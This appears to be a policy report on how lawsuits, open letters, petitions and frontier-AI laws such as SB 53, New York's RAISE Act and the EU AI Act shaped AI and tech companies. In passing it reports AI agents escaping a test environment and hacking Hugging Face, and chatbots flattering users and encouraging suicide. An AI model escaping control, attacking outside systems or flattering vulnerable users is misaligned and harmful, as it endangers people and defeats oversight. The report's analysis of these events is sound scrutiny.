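Facebook used to let advertisers choose their audience by age, sex, postcode and many other traits. In October 2016 the news site ProPublica bought a housing advertisement that excluded users Facebook had classed as having a Black, Asian or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook promised to fix the problem, but a year later it approved new ProPublica advertisements that excluded several protected groups.

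American civil rights law forbids discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit, and lets private parties sue over it. The National Fair Housing Alliance invented a property company and submitted dozens of advertisements that excluded women or families with children. Facebook accepted them, and the alliance sued in March 2018. Fair housing groups can often show an injury of their own, because the Supreme Court held in 1982 that discrimination harms such groups when it drains their resources. The ACLU, the Communications Workers of America and others brought cases over job advertisements hidden from women and older workers.

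Facebook settled five of these cases together in March 2019 for just under $5 million. It agreed to build a separate system for housing, job and credit advertisements, where advertisers could not target people by age, sex or postcode, or choose an area with a radius of less than fifteen miles. It also agreed to let anyone search its American housing advertisements. This is strong evidence that the suits changed the product, because the changes were specific and closely matched the plaintiffs' claims, and Facebook had not solved the problem when only journalists were complaining. Government pressure also helped. Washington State's attorney general had already won a narrower promise in 2018, and federal housing officials were investigating.

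The settlement changed what advertisers could choose but had less effect on Facebook's algorithm, which determines who in the chosen audience sees an advertisement. In April 2019 researchers led by Muhammad Ali at Northeastern University reported that their advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, although they had used the same targeting for other jobs. The plaintiffs could not easily have included the algorithm in their original claims, because outsiders had little evidence about it. The federal government sued over the algorithm in 2022, and the company agreed to build a system to reduce such differences in who sees housing advertisements.

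### The families who sued Character.AI

The chatbot cases began with people who had suffered serious harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to Character.AI's chatbots. The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a private firm, represented her.

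In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech. If she had held that they were, AI companies could have asked courts to dismiss similar suits before discovery. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also sued the company.

Character.AI announced its largest change, ending open-ended chats for users under 18, in October 2025 without a court order. The announcement came a year after Garcia's suit and about six weeks after three more families sued. But by then the FTC's inquiry was under way, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators had, just a day earlier, proposed banning AI companions for minors. The suits probably contributed more than the complaints to the FTC about the same chatbots, because the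 families were suing over harm to minors, but no single cause stands out.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and the other families on undisclosed terms. The families avoided a trial about their children's deaths, but no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. In Musk's case against OpenAI, by contrast, the trial made internal records available to reporters and other plaintiffs.

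### What bankruptcy does to a remedy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company's computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and that its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

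Bankruptcy generally pauses private suits against a company, and people with injury claims are usually paid after lenders whose loans are secured by its assets. Character.AI owed more than $50 million and began the sale process with a $20 million offer from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Anyone injured by the chatbots who had not yet settled could therefore win in court and still collect little. Having Google as a second defendant mattered because Google could afford to pay.

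The restrictions on minors are also at risk. Character.AI adopted its age limit voluntarily, so there is no injunction from the families' cases to bind a new owner, and a buyer can often acquire a bankrupt company's assets free of earlier claims. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that on 14 October state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, and that the sale would exclude accounts and data belonging to users under 18. The court still had to approve the sale.

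### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, with the Tech Justice Law Project among their lawyers. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and they asked the court to order safeguards including parental controls. OpenAI promised parental controls the same day and released them on 29 September. The suit is a likely cause because OpenAI responded so quickly and with a measure the parents had specifically requested, although 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about harm to children only a day before the suit.

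In November 2025 the same nonprofit and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits, mostly about GPT-4o, which users found unusually warm and the plaintiffs considered dangerously flattering. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. These suits are less clearly responsible for that change, because OpenAI had already tried to retire the model in August 2025, before any of them were filed, and had brought it back when users protested.

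Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued in June 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, GPT-4o reinforced his belief that he was Jesus Christ during a manic episode and encouraged him on the day in March 2025 when he attempted suicide. He survived, so he can sue on his own behalf and testify about how the conversations affected him. He wants damages and an injunction requiring safeguards for other users.

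Lines's best evidence is the record of his own chats, which he could quote at length without OpenAI's cooperation. He also makes claims about the company's decisions, including that it squeezed months of safety tests into a week, and a jury can't properly assess those without discovery. He must also prove that the chatbot caused his injury. OpenAI can point out that his illness came first, and he will have to show that a safer design would have made a difference.

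| Filing | Product change that followed | Gap | Evidence that the suit caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, 22 October 2024 | Suicide-prevention notices and new limits for minors, 22 October 2024 | Same day | Moderate; the company may have prepared them earlier |
| Texas families v. Character Technologies, 9 December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers, announced 12 December 2024 | 3 days | Moderate; too quick to have been built in response |
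| Three more families v. Character Technologies, September 2025 | End of open-ended chats for minors, announced 29 October 2025 | 6 weeks | Moderate |
| Raine v. OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, released 29 September 2025 | 5 weeks | Fairly strong |
| Seven suits against OpenAI, 6 November 2025 | GPT-4o withdrawn from ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | 14 weeks | Weak |
| Lines v. OpenAI, June 2026 | None known | None | None |

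### Florida takes up similar claims

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Uthmeier called it the first suit by a state against the company, according to Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). Florida accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it could encourage suicide and make children dependent on it. The families had made similar accusations, but Florida's suit also covers mass shootings, false information and the collection of children's data.

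The overlap does not show that the families or their lawyers prompted the state to act. Florida could rely on press investigations, OpenAI's advertisements and the Musk trial, all of which were public. An attorney general also has political reasons to sue an unpopular technology company.

Unlike the families, Florida can challenge deceptive advertising without finding an injured plaintiff or proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because its consumer law authorises the attorney general to sue in the public interest. The state is also asking the court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, a claim that traditionally covers harm to a whole community, and to order OpenAI to remedy it. Parents may reasonably put their own family first when they settle, whereas a state can insist on changes that protect everyone.

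### What the successful suits had in common

In the suits that changed a product, the plaintiffs could name someone the product had harmed. Garcia and the Raines had each lost a child. The fair housing groups could show they had spent their own money fighting discrimination, and Illinois law treated taking a faceprint as an injury in itself.

They could also point to a law that fitted the harm. In the Clearview class action, the proposed settlement gave an Illinois resident ten times as much as someone in a state without a suitable law, although the company had treated their photographs in the same way. The appeals court called the nationwide claim "speculative". The chatbot plaintiffs had no statute written for their situation, so they relied on product liability, the long-established law of defective goods, which Conway was willing to apply to an app.

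Finally, the plaintiffs had good evidence before discovery began. The fair housing groups had their test advertisements, and the families had the chats. Such records are much harder to get when a chatbot helps one person hurt another, because the victim has no access to the attacker's account. They may not exist at all when the harm has not happened yet, which is one difficulty facing the November 2026 suit to halt AI development.

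## What do public letters and petitions achieve?

A group does not need an injured client, a suitable law or evidence from inside a company to publish a letter. Groups have therefore used letters to make some of the boldest demands in AI policy, including a halt to training the most capable models. The number of signatures has mattered much less than who receives the letter and what that person can withhold from the company. More than 30,000 people signed a call for a pause in 2023, but no developer paused. Two years later, a coalition petitioned one official who could obstruct a deal OpenAI wanted. Within a month, OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan, though the petition was only one reason.

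### The 2023 call for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every major developer. If the companies would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new AI regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm caused by AI.

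Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter, which 31,810 people eventually signed. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now."

The letter went to companies that could pause but did not want to go first. Governments were the fallback, but no American agency had clear authority to order a moratorium, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy found when it asked the FTC that same month to halt releases of GPT-4. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was correcting an early draft of the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail, rather than complying with it. Musk announced his own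 AI company, xAI, in July.

It is harder to tell whether the letter changed public debate. In September 2023 FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told the *Guardian* that the letter had made alarm about AI respectable. He cited US Senate hearings and Britain's planned global summit on AI safety. Both came after the letter, but ChatGPT's rapid growth was already drawing politicians' attention to AI, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, left Google to speak about the dangers. The letter probably made some of this attention come sooner.

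Some critics thought the letter drew the wrong kind of attention. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, whose research the letter cites in its first footnote, rejected it within days. They argued that talk of uncontrollable digital minds exaggerated what the products could do and distracted people from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a different criticism in September 2026. He called the letter premature because the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). He wrote that studying their dangers was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for research, but a weaker one to a pause for building institutions, since that work could have started before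 the models became dangerous.

FLI has since collected far more signatures for a stronger demand. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, has 134,015 signatures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took up the idea of a ban in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*), but Congress has not passed one.

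### OpenAI's change of corporate form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public's benefit. In 2019 it moved its staff, research and computing into a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control and let a new for-profit corporation run the business.

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene at OpenAI. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) starts from the rule that a charity holds everything it owns in trust for its charitable purpose. The attorney general enforces that trust and can sue if the charity's directors let private investors benefit from its assets. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, but the coalition argued that Bonta had jurisdiction because the organisation's headquarters, assets and main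 activities were in California.

The coalition accepted that the 2019 arrangement had been technically lawful because the nonprofit's board still controlled the company, but argued that this control had since proved ineffective. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but investors and others with a financial interest got him reinstated, and most of the directors who had opposed him left. The new plan would remove even the board's formal control, and the charity would give up its say over a technology it was founded to keep safe.

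With this argument, the groups could raise the dangers of advanced AI under a much older body of law, without having to show that any OpenAI product had hurt anyone. They also had a precedent from the 1990s. When nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies, California regulators insisted that the full value of the charities' assets go to independent foundations, and the coalition wanted the same from OpenAI.

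Other groups added letters of their own. Later in April, former OpenAI employees, Hinton and other academics published *Not For Private Gain*, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. In August the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, organised a letter that put seven questions about the deal to OpenAI itself. (OpenAI later served legal demands on several of its critics.)

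On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The two states finished their reviews in late October and allowed a revised deal to go ahead with conditions.

| What the groups asked for | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Halt the restructuring and sue OpenAI (petition) | Neither state sued, and both let the deal proceed |
| Account for and protect the full value of the charity's assets (petition) | Partly met: Delaware reviewed whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit, which received about 26% of the company |
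| Move the assets to a separate nonprofit with an independent board (petition) | Not met: the same nonprofit kept them, but within a year at least two of its directors must have no seat on the company's board |
| Keep the nonprofit in control (*Not For Private Gain*) | Met on paper: the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |

The petition cannot have started the official scrutiny. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the state's review began more than a year before it ended, which puts its start in 2024. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said her office and Bonta's had prompted OpenAI's change of plan, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. But OpenAI said in May that it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and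 talking to the two attorneys general. Companies seldom give their critics credit, so this is fairly good evidence that the campaign contributed. The campaign achieved least on the petition's most distinctive demand, the transfer to an independent nonprofit.

The campaign had force because the two attorneys general could obstruct the restructuring OpenAI wanted. Investors would hesitate to put money into the new structure while either attorney general might sue to undo it, and Fortune (2025) described Delaware's statement of no objection as a critical regulatory hurdle. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because SoftBank, its largest new investor, could cut its investment by billions of dollars if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025.

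Delay hurt OpenAI, though it usually helps a company that faces a complaint, so Bonta and Jennings could win concessions without going to court. The coalition only had to influence how the two officials used an advantage they already had.

The value of the conditions is disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit's safety and security committee can stop the release of a product. OpenAI had already given the committee the power to delay releases in 2024, so the main gain was that a company policy became a commitment to the states. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told the newspaper that the nonprofit's control was illusory, because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit".

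A power to stop releases also does not cover some of the most serious risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee may review how OpenAI develops its models, but a veto over launches would not have prevented that break-in.

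Few other campaigns could copy this one. Google, Meta and xAI have no controlling charity for an attorney general to protect, and OpenAI needed the officials' agreement only once. Advocacy groups can still report breaches of the conditions, but the states gave up their strongest bargaining position when they agreed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and about 1,300 by early August. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta AI's chief scientist).

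The signatories wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not ask for a pause or ask their employers to do anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

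These signatories had an advantage over FLI's because many of them worked with unreleased models every day. Their warning that AI was beginning to speed up its own development was about their own workplaces. But they were also less independent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and the company publicly supported it. A letter that the companies helped write was unlikely to demand anything they strongly opposed.

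It also let critics accuse the signatories of serving their employers' interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in September that labs worried about the pace could slow themselves down. When Amodei later proposed a law, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. Such suspicions can make even an accurate warning less persuasive. Outside groups have less to gain commercially, but they cannot see the evidence.

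John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. If each company would prefer to slow down as long as its rivals did too, learning that the rivals agree removes much of the obstacle. But public agreement changes little without a way to verify and enforce it if each company would rather race ahead while the others slow down, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

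On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic had also postponed some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These concessions are real but small for an industry whose leaders all said they wanted to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and asks instead for legal limits on the pace of development.

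The letter was probably not the main cause even of these steps. It mostly made existing agreement visible. In June, before the letter appeared, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. In September Amodei attributed his change of mind to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the Hugging Face incident.

Governments did less. The Trump administration had already shown that it could hold back models when it restricted new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier that summer. But in September Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency moratorium. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could help in a crisis but does not slow AI development.

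On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. The accord included no way to control the pace of development, and Trump said the same day that the government would not limit it. By early December Congress had passed no law on the subject.

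### A letter to the British prime minister

On 1 December 2026 the heads and senior staff of ten organisations, including Big Brother Watch and Privacy International, wrote to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) asks for an AI bill that would

- place binding duties on everyone involved in developing and using AI
- ban uses that are incompatible with human rights
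- guarantee an independent regulator with enough power and money
- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain signed in 2024
- allow no exemptions that would weaken these protections.

A parliamentary committee had recommended rights-based regulation two months earlier, and the government had missed its 14 November deadline to reply. The signatories were therefore asking Burnham for something already overdue, and they reminded him of his promise to be "clear-eyed" about AI's risks. The day before, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had praised him for proposing a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

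The letter had received no public answer by 4 December, but three days is too short a time to conclude much from that. Burnham can introduce a bill, so the letter has gone to someone with the power to act. But he faces no definite loss if he ignores it, whereas Bonta's silence could have cost OpenAI a great deal of money. The signatories are more likely to get the overdue reply than the bill.

### Do letters take the place of action?

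There is little sign that advocacy groups write letters instead of using other routes, although a common objection is that letters make people feel they have acted when they have only attracted attention. Signing a letter in 2023 certainly took Musk little effort, but Encode published a joint letter with FLI in October 2023 and later helped bring the FTC complaint about Replika. The coalition that wrote to Bonta supplied 29 pages of facts and charity law, which his staff could use in an investigation.

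Publicity can also make an official work harder, as it did in the experiment on Chinese polluters. But each appeal in that experiment concerned a particular firm's violation, and FLI's letter could not name one because training a very large model was legal. Even a precise letter to the right agency can fail if the company benefits from silence, as happened when the coalition wrote to the FTC about Meta's use of chatbot conversations.

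The objection applies better to the people who receive letters. The September accord let the White House answer months of warnings without accepting any duty to act, and let the companies show they had promised something. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no advocacy group, regulator or court can enforce it. Amodei, who signed both the July letter and the accord, wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

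## What can outsiders file under the new laws on frontier AI?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, makes some of the AI industry's voluntary promises binding. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is their own plan for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. An outsider who catches a developer ignoring its framework has therefore found a breach of the law. The European Union's AI Act also covers frontier models and lets anyone complain about a breach. But neither law gives nonprofits the rights noyb has under the GDPR to have a complaint handled and to go to court if the authority does nothing.

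### What SB 53 requires

The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Many of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Companies don't always disclose how much computing a model took, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law covers a particular company. The legislature evidently saw this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and aim for ones that outsiders can verify.

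SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A complaint has to show both the scale of the harm and the model's conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's otherwise helpful explainer, *California’s SB 53*, lists them as alternatives, which would make the law far broader. A group worried about a chatbot that encourages suicide would still have to rely on the older consumer laws.

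The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under the framework. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

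SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making them about following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In one respect it goes further than the FTC's rule against deception. Nobody has to show that the statement was likely to mislead a consumer, so a false claim in a technical report would be enough.

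Much of the most useful information stays secret. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries under California's freedom of information law. Developers can also black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe what they removed and why. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

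A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law gives advocacy groups and victims no private right of action. But employees who work on the most serious risks can report dangers to the attorney general, sue an employer that retaliates, and recover their legal fees if they win.

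*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind this design. The companies know most about the risks, so the law leaves them to devise their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, which government bodies then check. Outsiders can help check it, but SB 53 gives the public a formal role only in reporting incidents.

### Reports from the public

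Members of the public can report a safety incident to California, although the state doesn't have to read their reports. The law required the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to create a reporting system for developers and members of the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a portal where both can file confidentially. A report gives the date, briefly describes the incident, explains why it qualifies as a safety incident, and states whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

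Developers have 15 days to report an incident they discover, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cal OES "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" reports from the public, and it does not have to reply to the person who filed. From January 2027, it must also produce an anonymized annual summary of incidents, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The summary will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so it will not reflect public reports that the office never reviewed.

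The definition of a "critical safety incident" is a bigger obstacle. Loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The same is true of stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk materialising. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

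*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell below this threshold. The state later said that about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Nobody was physically hurt, which rules out the loss-of-control category. The deception category is more arguable. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, so the agents may have acted outside any test designed to provoke deceit. Anyone who reported the attack on that basis would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

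The attack on Hugging Face does suggest that a public portal is worth having. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, days later. A victim can therefore notice an incident before the developer does, and under SB 53 a victim is a member of the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the suit under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

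### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

SB 53's first public test came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. Within days, the Midas Project, the AI watchdog that had questioned OpenAI about its restructuring, accused the company of breaking the framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) gives the best account of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

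The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI, which had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk, did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing it.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model with a high cybersecurity rating also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work for a long time without human help. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the GPT-5.3-Codex system card to clarify the meaning. It believed that the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

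SB 53 makes the framework binding, but OpenAI relied on the system card to clarify it. If the framework already limited the safeguards to highly autonomous models, the system card only explained an existing rule. Otherwise, OpenAI was relaxing the rule, a material change that belongs in a revised framework with a published justification. OpenAI's concession about the wording makes it harder to argue that the limit was there all along. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that had complained to the FTC about Replika, went further, writing after he read the documents that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

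Even if a court agreed that the wording was unclear, that might not excuse OpenAI. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process", and the exception could protect that claim even if it was wrong. There is no such exception for failing to follow the framework itself. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 offers no guidance on interpreting it. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, but that rule may not apply to a safety framework, which is not a contract.

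The two sides also disagreed about the model's autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is relevant, but a model can do well on long coding tasks without being able to run a cyberattack from start to finish by itself. OpenAI's tests might settle the matter, but outsiders cannot repeat its experts' judgement and have to trust the company.

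The Midas Project's strongest argument was that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This would have been easy, since SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework at any time. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the framework.

California Attorney General Bonta, the only official who could seek a penalty, has not publicly answered the allegation. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known, and the Midas Project has no right to demand one. The office does disclose some investigations. In September it announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) made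 public its demand for information from OpenAI. Its silence in February could mean that it was investigating, had decided not to, or had not yet looked at the allegation.

### What published commitments make possible

The Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing OpenAI's own published documents, without relying on a leak, an injured client or its own tests. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had also used an OpenAI system card in its complaint about GPT-4, but it had no specific rule to hold OpenAI to. SB 53 created such a rule by requiring OpenAI to follow its own framework.

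A published framework also lets outsiders complain sooner. The Midas Project made its accusation within days of the release. But a developer may publish its risk summary on the day it releases a model, so outsiders who rely on the summary will usually be too late to stop the release. They get no summary for a model that the company keeps for internal use.

Outsiders can only hold a developer to what it chose to promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low bar, since a company can pick its own plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that commits to a specific safeguard at a specific risk level can be penalized for falling short, while a
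promise of "appropriate measures" is hard to prove broken. The law limits this a little by listing ten subjects that every framework must address and by making companies publicly justify material changes. *Trust but Verify* includes the level of detail in frameworks among the decisions California still has to make. The Codex dispute is a good argument for more detail, because it was about whether one safeguard depended on one condition or two.

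### New York's RAISE Act

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version that the legislature sent to Governor Kathy Hochul banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

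Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December 2025. The final version follows SB 53 much more closely, and the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, the attorney general enforces the law. The main gain for an advocacy group is a second attorney general to complain to. The group can use a framework that a developer published for California to support a complaint in New York, and New York's attorney general may take an interest in a case that California's ignored.

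### Who can complain under the EU AI Act?

The EU regulates frontier models more strictly than California does. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026, it can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to withdraw it from the market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

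The Act provides three ways to bring a problem to the authorities' attention.

| Provision | Who can use it | Who receives it | What it must allege | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 complaint | Any person or organisation | The relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national product regulator | A breach of the Act | Take it into account, under its own procedures |
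| Article 89 complaint | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | The AI Office | A breach by the model's developer | Nothing specific |
| Article 90 alert | The Act's scientific panel of independent experts | The AI Office | A concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the test for systemic risk | Nothing specific; the Commission may investigate |

A group can file a complaint under Article 85 of the EU AI Act without having an injured client. It also doesn't have to show that a company misused anyone's personal data, as it would under the GDPR. But unlike the GDPR, the Act sets no deadline for an answer and gives the complainant no right of its own to challenge the authority's failure to answer.

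A complaint about a frontier model faces a further problem because only the Commission, not national market surveillance authorities, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A national authority that receives such a complaint can ask the Commission to act, but the complainant cannot require it to do so. A civil society group could also write directly to the AI Office, which might welcome the letter. However, Article 89 gives the formal right to complain about a model's developer only to "downstream providers", the companies that build on its model.

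A firm that has built its product on a model may have information that the public lacks, such as technical documents from the developer or signs that the model's behaviour has changed. But it may not want to accuse a supplier it depends on. A complaint under Article 89 must be reasoned and set out the facts and the rules the developer has allegedly broken, so the firm would find it hard to complain discreetly.

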